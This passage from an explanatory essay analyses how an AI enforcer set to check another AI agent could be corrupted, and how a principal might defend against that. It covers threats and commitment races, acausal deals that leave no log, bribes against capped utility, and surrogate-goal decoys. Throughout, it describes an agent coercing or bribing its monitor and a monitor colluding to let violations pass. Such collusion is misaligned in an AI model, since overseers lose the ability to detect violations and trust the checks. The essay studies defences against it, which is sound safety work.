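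A principal therefore has reason to hide the workings of the agent and the enforcer from each other while inspecting both itself. This is sensible against bribes, but the enforcer's refusal to give in to threats can deter the agent only if the agent knows about it, just as robbers had to know about a time lock to be deterred by it. It would be best to prove to the agent that the enforcer will refuse, without revealing anything else about the enforcer's code.

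### Racing to commit

Schelling's advice to commit before the other side moves is harder to follow when both sides know it. Suppose the agent can reduce the enforcer's payoff by 80 by giving up 20 of its own. A successful violation is again worth 100 to the agent, and a report is worth 10 to the enforcer. The agent's payoff is listed first.

| | Enforcer stays flexible | Enforcer has committed to report |
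|---|---|---|
| Agent has committed to punish a report | 100, 0 | −20, −70 |
| Agent makes no threat | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |

If the agent commits first and the flexible enforcer finds out, the enforcer gives way, because 0 is better than −70. If the enforcer commits first and the agent finds out, the agent makes no threat. Each therefore wants to commit first, but if they commit at the same time, both suffer. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, called this the commitment races problem in 2019.

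The agent can risk committing itself without knowing whether the enforcer has already committed. It expects to come out ahead if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that the enforcer has not. The enforcer gains nothing from its commitment unless the agent learns of it before making its own.

Superintelligent systems might predict each other's commitments before they are made, which makes it less clear who committed first. An enforcer could commit to refusing any threat made in the expectation that it would yield. An agent that foresaw this could commit to ignoring such refusals, and the enforcer could foresee that too. There is no accepted theory of who would win. Each party may also benefit from committing before it has thought carefully, since careful thought might reveal that the other has already committed, but an enforcer that hurries could bind itself to a badly written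 rule.

The principal's one advantage is that it can fix the enforcer's policy before it switches on the agent. That is a reason to do so early, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because an agent that has resolved to punish every refusal, regardless of who committed first, will still carry out its threat.

### Deals without communication

In acausal trade, two parties that never communicate benefit each other because each predicts that the other will do the same. An enforcer might let a violation pass because it predicts that the violator would reward it later, and no log would contain an offer. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* describes strategies written in ordinary language that can recognise similar strategies and cooperate with them without causal contact, although the strategies in its game are open to inspection.

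Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper on boxed oracles, suggests a way to prevent such deals in *Acausal trade barriers*. In his example, two AI systems are in separate places. Clippy values paperclips and Stapley values staples. Each can make either one of the item it values or ten of the item the other values. They reason in exactly the same way, and both know this, so each expects the other to make the same choice. Each therefore makes ten of the other's item, expecting to get ten of its own instead of one.

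Armstrong then changes what Clippy values. From the number of paperclips, *p*, he subtracts the number to be expected if Clippy had never come on, an event so unlikely that it hardly affects Clippy's other calculations:

*p*′ = *p* − E(*p* | Clippy never came on).

| What both systems do | Paperclips | Paperclips expected without Clippy | Clippy's new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make what the other values | 10 | 10 | 0 |
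| Make what they value themselves | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Stapley doesn't know whether Clippy is switched on, so if it trades, it will make ten paperclips either way. The subtraction therefore cancels everything Clippy gains from the trade but leaves the paperclip that Clippy makes on its own. If Armstrong changes Stapley's values in the same way, both systems stop trading.

The arithmetic is sound, but the method may not work in general. Armstrong says he is "still quite confused" by acausal trade and uses the example as a simplified substitute for it. A commenter raised the case of a trading partner that can check whether the other system exists. If Stapley could see that Clippy was off, it would make a staple instead. The number to subtract would then be 0, and the trade would be worth 10 to Clippy again. This is a serious problem for a principal, because an agent that submits its work to a checker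 can often tell whether the checker is running.

Another commenter worried that, as a side effect, Clippy might replace other paperclip makers with systems it controlled, so that their output counted as its own.

### Capping what the enforcer wants

A principal could build an enforcer for which no offer is worth much, instead of trying to block every offer. Carlsmith notes that rewards for good behaviour achieve the most for the resources spent when an AI system has "resource-satiable" values, which gain a lot from a small amount of resources and much less from more. He also warns that other AI systems may bid against humans for an AI system's cooperation. In the extreme case, the enforcer's utility (the measure of how well its aims are met) has a cap, which it already reaches through honest work.

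Suppose that honest work is worth 100 units of utility to the enforcer, and that an agent offers it a bribe worth a trillion but has only a one in a million chance of being able to deliver. If the enforcer's utility has no upper limit, the offer is worth a million on average, far more than honest work. If its utility can't exceed 100, the offer is worth at most 0.0001 on average, so even a vast bribe gives the enforcer almost no incentive when it is this unlikely to be delivered.

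A cap also works against more believable bribes. If there is a 25 per cent chance that the principal will discover the deal and leave the enforcer with nothing, taking the bribe gives the enforcer an average of 75, however large the bribe, compared with 100 for staying honest. Even a 1 per cent chance of discovery would make honesty better. But if discovery is impossible, the enforcer gets 100 either way and has no reason to prefer honesty, so the principal still needs back-checks.

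The cap doesn't protect the enforcer from threats. Suppose the agent threatens a harm of 40 and the enforcer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the agent will carry it out. The enforcer's expected payoff from reporting is now 72, less than the 75 it expects from giving way.

A floor under the enforcer's utility doesn't solve this, because it weakens the principal's penalty as much as the agent's threat. If nothing can push the enforcer's utility below 90, the worst threat lowers its expected utility by only 7, but the 25 per cent chance of discovery lowers it by only 2.5.

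Honest work must also reach the cap reliably. If the enforcer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the principal will break its promise or lose control, honesty is worth 90 per cent of the cap on average. An agent could offer protection that makes the reward 99 per cent secure, and accepting would be worth about 94 per cent of the cap even with a 5 per cent chance of discovery. The principal therefore has to make its promises credible, and Carlsmith suggests setting aside a channel for messages to AI systems and never using it to deceive them.

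The largest obstacle is getting a trained system to have such a cap. A cap is easy to write in a formula, but Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI essay that developers have no general way to give a trained system particular inner aims or to check that it has them. A system could act throughout training as if its wants were capped and still accept a large enough offer later.

### Decoys for threats

Tobias Baumann, who studies how advanced AI could cause large-scale suffering, proposed in 2018 that AI systems could deflect threats with surrogate goals. A surrogate goal is an extra aim that someone can frustrate without doing much harm. Suppose an AI warden protects a hospital's records, and its designers also give it a slightly stronger goal of protecting a file of random digits. An agent that wants to pressure the warden now does best to threaten the file. If the warden refuses and the agent carries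 out its threat, the hospital loses nothing of value.

The decoy works only if the warden gives in to threats against the file at least as readily as it would have to threats against the records. Otherwise the agent would go back to threatening the records. Suppose the warden gives in to six threats in ten. The other four end in attacks on the records if there is no decoy, but only in the loss of a worthless file if there is one. In both cases the warden lets six violations pass. A surrogate goal thus limits the harm from refused threats but doesn't make the warden any harder to corrupt.

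It might even make corruption more common. If the file is easier to reach than the records, agents that could never have attacked the records can now threaten the warden. The hospital could guard the file as carefully as the records, but it would be spending money to protect random digits. In an emergency, the warden might also save the file before the records, since it cares about the file more.

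An agent could also recognise the decoy. If it can read the warden's design, it will know that the hospital doesn't care about the file, and it can threaten the records to put pressure on the hospital's managers instead. A warden that can modify itself might remove an aim it recognises as a decoy. To be convincing, the goal must be one the warden really holds and will keep, so designers face the same problem as with a cap.

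A surrogate goal, such as protecting a worthless file, may be most useful as a backup for a warden that has committed itself to refusing every threat. Agents that believe the commitment have no reason to threaten the warden, and those that don't may attack the file instead of something that matters.
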